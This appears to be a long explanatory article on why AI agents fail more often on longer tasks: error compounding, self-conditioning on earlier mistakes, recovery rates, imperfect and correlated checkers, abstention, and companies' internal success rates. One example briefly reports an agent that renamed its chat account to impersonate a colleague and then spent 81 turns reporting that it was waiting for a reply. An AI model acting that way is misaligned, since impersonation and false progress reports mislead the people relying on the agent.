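The Weibull and log-logistic curves both fit METR's data, because 228 tasks aren't enough to distinguish a 74% success rate from a 76% one. The curves differ on very short tasks, where making a task ten times shorter cuts the chance of failure by a factor of about four on the Weibull curve and almost seven on the log-logistic one. Getting from a 50% failure rate to 1% takes several tenfold reductions in task length, and the difference between the curves grows with each.

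Ord puts the gap at a factor of 20, but in this example it is just under five. A factor of 20 seems too high for an agent with a *k* of 0.6, because it would require a log-logistic curve noticeably steeper than the Weibull curve in the middle, where most of the data are. Ord's conclusion holds with either factor. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve as more plausible in advance, but considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

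### Longer tasks may simply be harder

Jacob Hilton offers a different explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A long task has more subtasks than a short one, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. In Hilton's model, an agent succeeds if it can complete the hardest subtask, and the number of steps has no effect of its own.

In this model, the agent draws *m* random numbers, the task draws *n* from the same range, and the agent succeeds if it holds the highest number. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is m/(m + n). If *n* is proportional to the length of the task, this is METR's log-logistic curve with β equal to 1. The fitted values of β for language models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and were mostly a little below 1, as expected if errors in the human times flatten the curve.

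Ord replied that it would be more natural to model an agent as facing the subtasks one after another, each with its own chance of success, than to compare only the highest numbers. Hilton acknowledged that agents also fail on subtasks easier than the hardest one, and thought the ideal model would combine both ideas.

The explanations lead to different advice. An operator can cut the work into short pieces and check each one if the problem is many small risks adding up, but this doesn't make a single hard subtask any easier. In the Checkers Jumping experiments, for example, the models failed on a few difficult moves even though they had to produce only one move per call.

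METR's curves can't show whether errors accumulate at a constant rate within a task, because each task has only one length. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a 5% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks and 57.6% of two-hour tasks, so the hazard rate seems to be 27.5% in the first hour and 20.5% in the second. It seems to fall to 5% by the tenth hour because nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, even though the rate within each task is constant.

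Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that mixtures of constant hazard rates can produce any Weibull curve with *k* up to 1 and any log-logistic curve with β up to 1. If β is below 1, the hazard rate could even be rising within every task. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard rate, the fitted Weibull curve had a *k* of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 for real agents. Hamilton's result is therefore weak evidence that an agent's hazard rate falls as it works through a task.

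Running the same task several times helps test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is constant within each task, succeeding at a task four times in a row is as hard as completing a task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four successes in four runs should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was about 42%, so quadrupling a task's length reduced success more than requiring four successes did. On a Weibull curve, this corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which means the hazard rate rises during the task. But the result would look the same if longer tasks were harder from the first minute, as in Hilton's model.

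To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to check the steps within a run. Zhao tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, on chains of calculations of the form "multiply the last result by this number and add that one". The model completed the first 24 steps correctly in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed the same 24. The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

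Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In a later experiment, doubling the lists' length lowered accuracy by 11.5 points even though the model still had to report only 24 results. Asking for all 48 lowered it by another 1.3 points.

The p^n formula greatly overestimates success here. The success rate on 24-step chains was 87%, so the formula predicts 76% (0.87 squared) for 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that the actual rate was at most 22%. Part of the shortfall came from the first half becoming harder, but the second half also went much worse than the first. The experiment tested two small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other agents. Still, step accuracy in this experiment clearly depended on the length of the task.

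### When mistakes cause more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found another reason for the hazard rate to rise. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or know any facts, so its errors had to come from carrying out the steps.

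The researchers tested Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models of several sizes, first without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models were nearly flawless at looking up values and at adding two numbers when tested on each task separately. They struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

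Accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers scored each update relative to the total before it, so a wrong total didn't automatically count against later ones. To find the cause of the decline, they rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of the longer text. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. They call this further drop self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes once its context, the text it works from, contains its own earlier mistakes. A plausible reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with more errors.

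Larger models were more accurate after long histories, but they were no better at avoiding new mistakes when the history contained errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped as the share of planted errors rose.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that Alibaba had trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. The software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers in their new reasoning. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step, without such training, didn't remove the effect.

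Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | no more than 6 |

By the p^n formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. In principle a model could add all the numbers in parallel, so the test may not measure long sequences of steps. The researchers therefore repeated it with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found a similar pattern.

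Voting improved the results only slightly. At each turn, the researchers sampled many direct answers from a Gemma 3 model, using as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning would have, and took the most common one. MAKER, the system that completed a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi by voting, started each move with a fresh prompt, so there was never a long record of mistakes in the model's context when it voted.

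Asking the models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting old turns worked better, and the fewer turns a model could see, the longer it stayed accurate. But this task allows old turns to be deleted because the running total contains everything the next step needs from them, which is rarely true of real work.

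Sinha and colleagues also read another team's annotated records of failed agents. They estimate that self-conditioning resembled what happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a text-based household simulation. These estimates depend on a loose reading of the annotations, which counts, for example, agents that kept repeating an unsuccessful action.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

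The effect depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models from the same range could maintain a counter that only ever went up by one. They have more chances to make a mistake when every turn requires a lookup and an addition.

Reasoning protects models from earlier errors less than it had seemed to. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to verify these drafts before writing a new solution. On a set of hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% with no draft to 41% with one wrong draft and 30% with two. Its new solutions tended to have the same structure as the wrong ones. Most models still did worse when the prompt said that the draft was incorrect.

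This is compatible with the running-sum result, because the reasoning models in that experiment ignored their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told the models to study theirs. An agent debugging its own program also has to study its earlier work.

The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On the same questions, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 86.3% with two wrong drafts, and Gemini 3 Pro from 98.8% to 95%. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that the more errors ten models saw, the more likely they were to repeat them, but that training a model on problems with planted errors made it substantially more robust.

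Small agents can get stuck on a single failed action. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), rewording an error message had almost no effect on whether a model tried the same call again, but quoting the failed call in the message, as many programming tools do by default, made a repeat about twice as likely. An operator can fix this by changing the software that writes the message.

Deleting the history doesn't always help. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents given their full history with agents given a compressed one, on tasks of two to 32 steps. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and by half with the compressed one. Irrelevant padding didn't make the decline steeper. Zhao's longer lists, by contrast, contained numbers that the model had to sort through to find the right ones.

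### How often agents recover

LeCun's formula assumes that no mistake is repaired. Duan, Jia and colleagues tested this in *When to Intervene?* (2026) on 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. They repaired 55% of the errors in desktop tasks and 33% of those in web tasks.

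The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one took 78. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

If an agent promptly repairs a share *r* of its errors, only the remaining 1 − *r* are fatal, and the length of task it can manage grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). An agent with a 5% error rate per step completes 36% of 20-step tasks if it repairs none of its errors and 60% if it repairs half. Raising the share repaired from 46% to 66% lengthens the tasks an agent can manage by about 60%, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

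But this is still compounding, with a smaller error rate. In Dziri and colleagues' calculation, the success rate levels off only if a wrong state has some chance of becoming right again at every later step. Duan and colleagues found that recoveries cluster in the first few steps after an error, so an error that lasts beyond those steps is likely to remain.

Agents also did no better when they repaired only some of their errors than when they repaired none. They completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Agents probably repair more errors and succeed more often on easier tasks, so these figures don't measure the effect of repairing errors.

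*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unrepaired error. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

A study of 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together found that the fatal error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief.

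A run that has gone wrong often continues long afterward, which makes its first error look early, so the early errors don't necessarily show a falling hazard rate. The sample also excludes every run that an agent rescued, so it can't show how often recovery works. Claude annotated the runs. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, the error it identified was within one step of the one people had marked as decisive, but the researchers report no such comparison for its other judgments.

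Recovery rates vary widely with the type of error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted a mistake in a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model corrected the mistake in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning it in another 45%, and did not recover in the remaining 28%. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents whose tool calls were garbled by simulated chip faults went on to complete the task in only 3% to 26% of cases, depending on the model.

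### What is left of the compounding argument

Success still falls as tasks get longer, including for the newest models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, so the rate of decline depends on the agent software as well as the model.

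The evidence doesn't support a constant *p*. Raising a short-task success rate to a power greatly overestimated success on Zhao's calculations and, at least for humans, underestimated it in METR's data. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reasonably treats independent compounding as a baseline to test against, not an established law. It cites a simulated vending-machine business that capable models usually ran at a profit. But every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered, and these breakdowns showed no clear link to how full the context was.

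Agents can repair many errors, contrary to LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent, and those that do can work for longer. His assumption is roughly right for an error that has become part of an agent's plan, because later steps build on it. The formula therefore doesn't establish that long tasks are hopeless, or how often agents will succeed at them.

Very high success rates remain difficult to reach even on the more favourable curves. An operator who needs 99% has to measure the agent's success rate directly, on many tasks of the length and kind it will be given.

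## Can the errors be caught?

Few checkers outside mathematics reject every wrong answer, so how much retrying helps depends on how many wrong answers the checker accepts and whether a second check accepts the same ones.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and a checker accepts a share *t* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. Right answers that pass make up pt of all attempts, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)f. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore

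pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If the model is right 75% of the time and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.7125/0.7375, or 96.6%. If the checker examines every step of a ten-step job, the chance that all ten accepted answers are right is 0.966 to the tenth power, or about 71%, which is slightly lower than the 75% chance that a single unchecked step is right.

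Accepting wrong answers lowers accuracy much more than rejecting right ones. If the checker accepted only 80% of right answers, accuracy would fall from 96.6% to 96.0%. If it accepted 5% of wrong answers instead of 10%, accuracy would rise to 98.3%. For a 90% chance of getting through ten steps, the checker must accept no more than about 3% of wrong answers, and for 100 steps, no more than about 0.3%.

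A second checker with the same rates would add nothing if it missed the same errors as the first. If it missed different ones, it would raise the accuracy of one step to 99.6% and of the ten-step job to 96%.

Retrying can also make accepted answers less accurate. For the random agent from the earlier example, accepted answers are 96.6% accurate however often it retries. But if the checker judges each attempt independently, every time the fixed agent retries one of the 25 tasks it can't do, there is another 10% chance that a wrong answer is accepted.

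| Attempts allowed per task | Accuracy of accepted answers, random agent | Accuracy of accepted answers, fixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| 3 | 96.6% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 82.2% |
| No limit | 96.6% | 75% |

With no limit on attempts, the fixed agent eventually gets a wrong answer accepted on every task it can't do, so the checker prevents none of its errors. Real agents are a mixture of the two, so an operator with an imperfect checker should limit the number of attempts and treat repeated rejections as a sign that the task is too hard.

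### What different checkers miss

A proof checker has an *f* of almost zero for the statement in the code, but it can't detect when that statement is the wrong one. A test suite misses any fault that no test covers. Rerunning the suite doesn't help, because a faulty program that passes once will normally pass every time. A check of a database's final state can also miss failures, which is how the do-nothing agent could score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

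A language model can check things that no test suite can, such as a legal memo or a business plan. But it is likely to accept a mistake that it would have made itself, which is most obviously a problem when it checks its own answer.

### Models that review their own answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. After two rounds of review, the accuracy of one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school maths problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The wrong options on the common-sense test often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find fault with its answer may have pushed it towards another plausible option.

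Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but some of them used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's scores rose to 84.3% on maths problems and 89.7% on common-sense questions. The model could often find the right answer on another try, but without the key it couldn't detect when its answer was wrong. Having copies of the model debate each other didn't make up for the lack of a key. With nine responses per maths problem, debate scored 83.0%, below the 88.2% from a simple majority vote.

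Those models are now very old. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ones and found that the benefit depends on the task. It was largest on puzzles that ask which true and false values make a logical formula true. These values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these puzzles from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, the model's second pass changed 12.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

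Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-review with voting among extra attempts that use the same computing time, so some of the improvement may come from a second try. The strongest model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one percentage point on the BBEH multiple-choice questions. They suggest that such models already correct themselves while reasoning towards their first answer. If so, the success rate an operator measures already includes most of the benefit of self-correction.

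Part of the difficulty is that models are less likely to correct mistakes in their own text than in a user's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistakes in a user's message and in the model's own half-finished answer. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut this gap by 89.3%.

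Tsui blames the training data. In most ordinary collections of example answers, at least half of the examples contain no correction words, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 of these words, respectively.

Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, though. When Tsui presented errors that models had really made as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may lack the knowledge to recognise some of the others, and changing the wording won't help them catch those.

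*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that developers now mostly teach self-correction through reinforcement learning. It found that training on artificial mistakes didn't work, even when the mistakes covered a wide range of plausible errors. According to *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model trained on worked examples may learn to fix another model's errors but not its own, or it may get better at first answers but then hardly revise them.

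However, reinforcement learning seems to strengthen a model's existing ability to notice mistakes more than it creates that ability. In the same paper, models that reasoned poorly in Korean didn't learn to correct their wrong answers to maths problems in that language, even after reinforcement learning.

### Second opinions and shared errors

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covers 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which covers 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even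 those from different companies.

The effect on checking can be large. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time on questions with four options, and the system accepts an answer only if both give it. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong options at random, the accepted answers would be 96.4% accurate. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that they then agree on the wrong answer 60% of the time. The system accepts a right answer on 65% of questions and a wrong one on 9%, so its accuracy is only 88%. (The second 60% is the measured average, while the first is only for illustration.)

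A judging model makes the same kind of mistake when it grades other models. Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model as a judge and counted an answer as right if the judge agreed with it. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

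Larger panels help less than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

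To measure the loss, Kohli calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with this correlation can't raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it looks.

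Kohli's test may exaggerate the problem, since it deliberately included many sentences on which the 100 people disagreed. Some of the shared errors could be sensible readings that most people didn't choose. But models also share errors on questions with firmer answers. On the test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

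In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found 17 that none of them solved. That is 5.2%, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted, although 17 cases leave a wide margin of error. A system that has to choose one of the models' answers can be right on at most 94.8% of these problems. If it is allowed to reject every answer, it can avoid being wrong on the other 5.2%.

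Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), diverse groups of models gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The biggest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. But the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 there, because they left 5.5 more questions unanswered. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, wrong answers fell only from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100.

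An operator can also change how many votes an answer needs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. In their mathematical model, shared errors give majority voting a minimum error rate, no matter how many models vote. Choosing the required number of votes based on the harm from each kind of mistake reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. This is useful when a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal, but it doesn't remove the errors that all the models share.

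### Agents with a separate auditor

A checker that can inspect the results doesn't have to rely on its own opinion of an answer. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built around this idea. A manager sets one small subtask at a time, an executor carries it out, and an auditor then inspects the files, programs or screen. The same language model normally fills all three roles, with separate instructions for each.

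The auditor gets the executor's report but not the history of its actions or its reasoning. It may look at the computer but not change anything. The manager marks a subtask as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The next executor starts with a fresh context, so an earlier false belief is less likely to carry over.

The table compares this system with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, both running Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus. For OSWorld, the baseline instead comes from the benchmark's published results.

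| Benchmark | Without the auditing system | With it | Auditor's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (work across desktop and command line) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 38% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (long desktop tasks) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 25% |

These are large gains for an unchanged model, but they can't all be due to the auditor. The system also divides the task into smaller parts, clears the context between them and keeps a written record of what remains. In one published example, an agent working alone retried a frozen dialogue box for more than 400 steps, while the new system recorded the failure and moved on to the missing evidence. The record of unfinished work mattered at least as much there as the audit.

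The system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can detect a wrong result but can't give the model an ability it lacks. On 34 OSWorld tasks with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the number completed rose from seven to twelve, leaving 22 unfinished.

### Withholding doubtful answers

When neither a checker nor a retry can fix an answer, the system can withhold it. The formula for imperfect checkers also applies to this choice, with the model's own confidence as the checker.

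Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right. It is confident about 70 of its answers, of which 67 are right, and unsure about the other 30, of which eight are right. If it gives only the confident answers, its accuracy rises from 75% to 96%. But it also withholds eight right answers, and 30 questions still need an answer from another source.

How much this helps depends on discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model is either confident or not, with nothing in between, its discrimination is (1 + t − f)/2, where *t* and *f* are the shares of its right and wrong answers about which it is confident. Three models that are all right on 75 of 100 questions could do very differently:

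| Discrimination | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 70 | 67 | 3 | 96% |
| 0.72 | 69 | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| 0.52 | 69 | 52.5 | 16.5 | 76% |

The Princeton group measured the lower two values for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on airline tasks. At 0.52, withholding nearly a third of the answers achieves almost nothing.

Whether a model expresses doubt is a poor guide to whether its answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt, so an operator who relies on the model to sound unsure will miss most of the errors. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest, a discrimination of only 0.56.

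It works better to ask the model each question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagree. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article, tested this on 4,326 factual questions. Asked once, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 71% and wrong on 28%. Asked twice, it was right on 61% and wrong on 9%, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 72% to 87%. For GPT-5, the same method raised accuracy on answered questions from 53% to 75%.

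Gemini still gave about a third as many wrong answers as before, presumably because it often made the same mistake twice, just as two different models can share an error.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess because developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. A right answer normally earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

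OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and withheld an answer on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and withheld an answer on 52%. The older model has higher accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors.

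Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and penalising wrong answers to match. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses h/(1 − h) points, where *h* is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is exactly 75% sure can expect 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, and answering is worthwhile only if it is more confident than that. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. GPT-5-thinking-mini's test results would then score −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's −51, although neither model was told about a penalty.

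The proposal has some practical problems. The 2026 article, which develops the same argument, concedes that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that some benchmarks already give credit for withholding an answer, but that errors in the answer key can penalise a model that was right to withhold one.

It is also unclear whether models can follow such a rule. In the 2026 article, four leading models withheld more answers as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

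Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found an even weaker response to the threshold in 12 versions of small open models. Telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. The threshold still had little effect when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

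Training may fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for teaching a model to adapt its decisions to the threshold the user states. An earlier attempt by another team had failed to make a model behave differently at different thresholds.

An operator can also apply the threshold outside the model. The software prompts the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the estimate is below the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold never increases the number of answers. But when Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain". The operator therefore has to set the threshold using the kind of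 questions the system will face.

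## Do measured success rates hold in real work?

Like a confidence threshold, a success rate measured on one kind of task may not hold on another. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a fixed way of scoring results, but the work people delegate often has neither. AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at jobs their staff give them, and the rates are much lower than you would expect from METR's time horizons.

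For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too generous a headline, because the 79% refers to whole monitoring jobs, each of which may include many checks. Somebody still needs to watch the agents, since they failed at about one in five of these jobs.

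Researchers value the agents anyway. In a survey described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

### How OpenAI estimated success

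In OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Task lengths were estimates of how long each task would take a human, whereas METR times people doing many of its tasks.

The September figures left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true rate could be from 37% to 57%. The classifier can also make mistakes. If it recognised 95% of real successes but also counted 15% of failures as successes, a reported rate of 46% would mean a true rate of about 39%. Both problems can affect any estimate of this kind. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

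Success rates also depend on whether successes with human help count. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut that success rate by more than half. OpenAI could still announce in the same report that it had an "automated research intern" capable of some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, because it defined the intern as working under human direction.

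OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs. Their overall success rate is 30% if monitoring makes up a tenth of the jobs and 52% if it makes up half. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall into the same group.

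Changes in what researchers delegated could have raised or lowered the average. According to the September report, the use of agents for monitoring and technical help grew notably, which would raise the average if agents are good at both, but researchers also delegated more high-level and long tasks, which would probably lower it. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a similar trend toward long tasks among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task estimated to take an experienced human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The doubling from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much more capable they became.

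### Google's code changes

Google published a different measure in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, concludes that AI research and development is not accelerating significantly from end to end, although some parts are becoming automated.

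The remaining 12% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% as a success rate, because OpenAI counts tasks that somebody chose to give to an agent, while Google counts changes to its code. Google also counts a programmer as contributing to a change whether they correct one line or rewrite the whole thing. Its figure still shows how rarely Google adds code without human involvement, even when AI writes most of it.

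### A gap of 33 times

Naam used the companies' data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

METR hasn't measured every model these companies use, so Naam estimated the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Models with a higher index tend to have longer METR horizons. For the best models available on September 1, this method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. The ratios of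 33 and 41 instead compare the internal horizons with estimates for the companies' own models, which would be between six and seven hours.

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates gives a similar result. The curve used for the table passes through both rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
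|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
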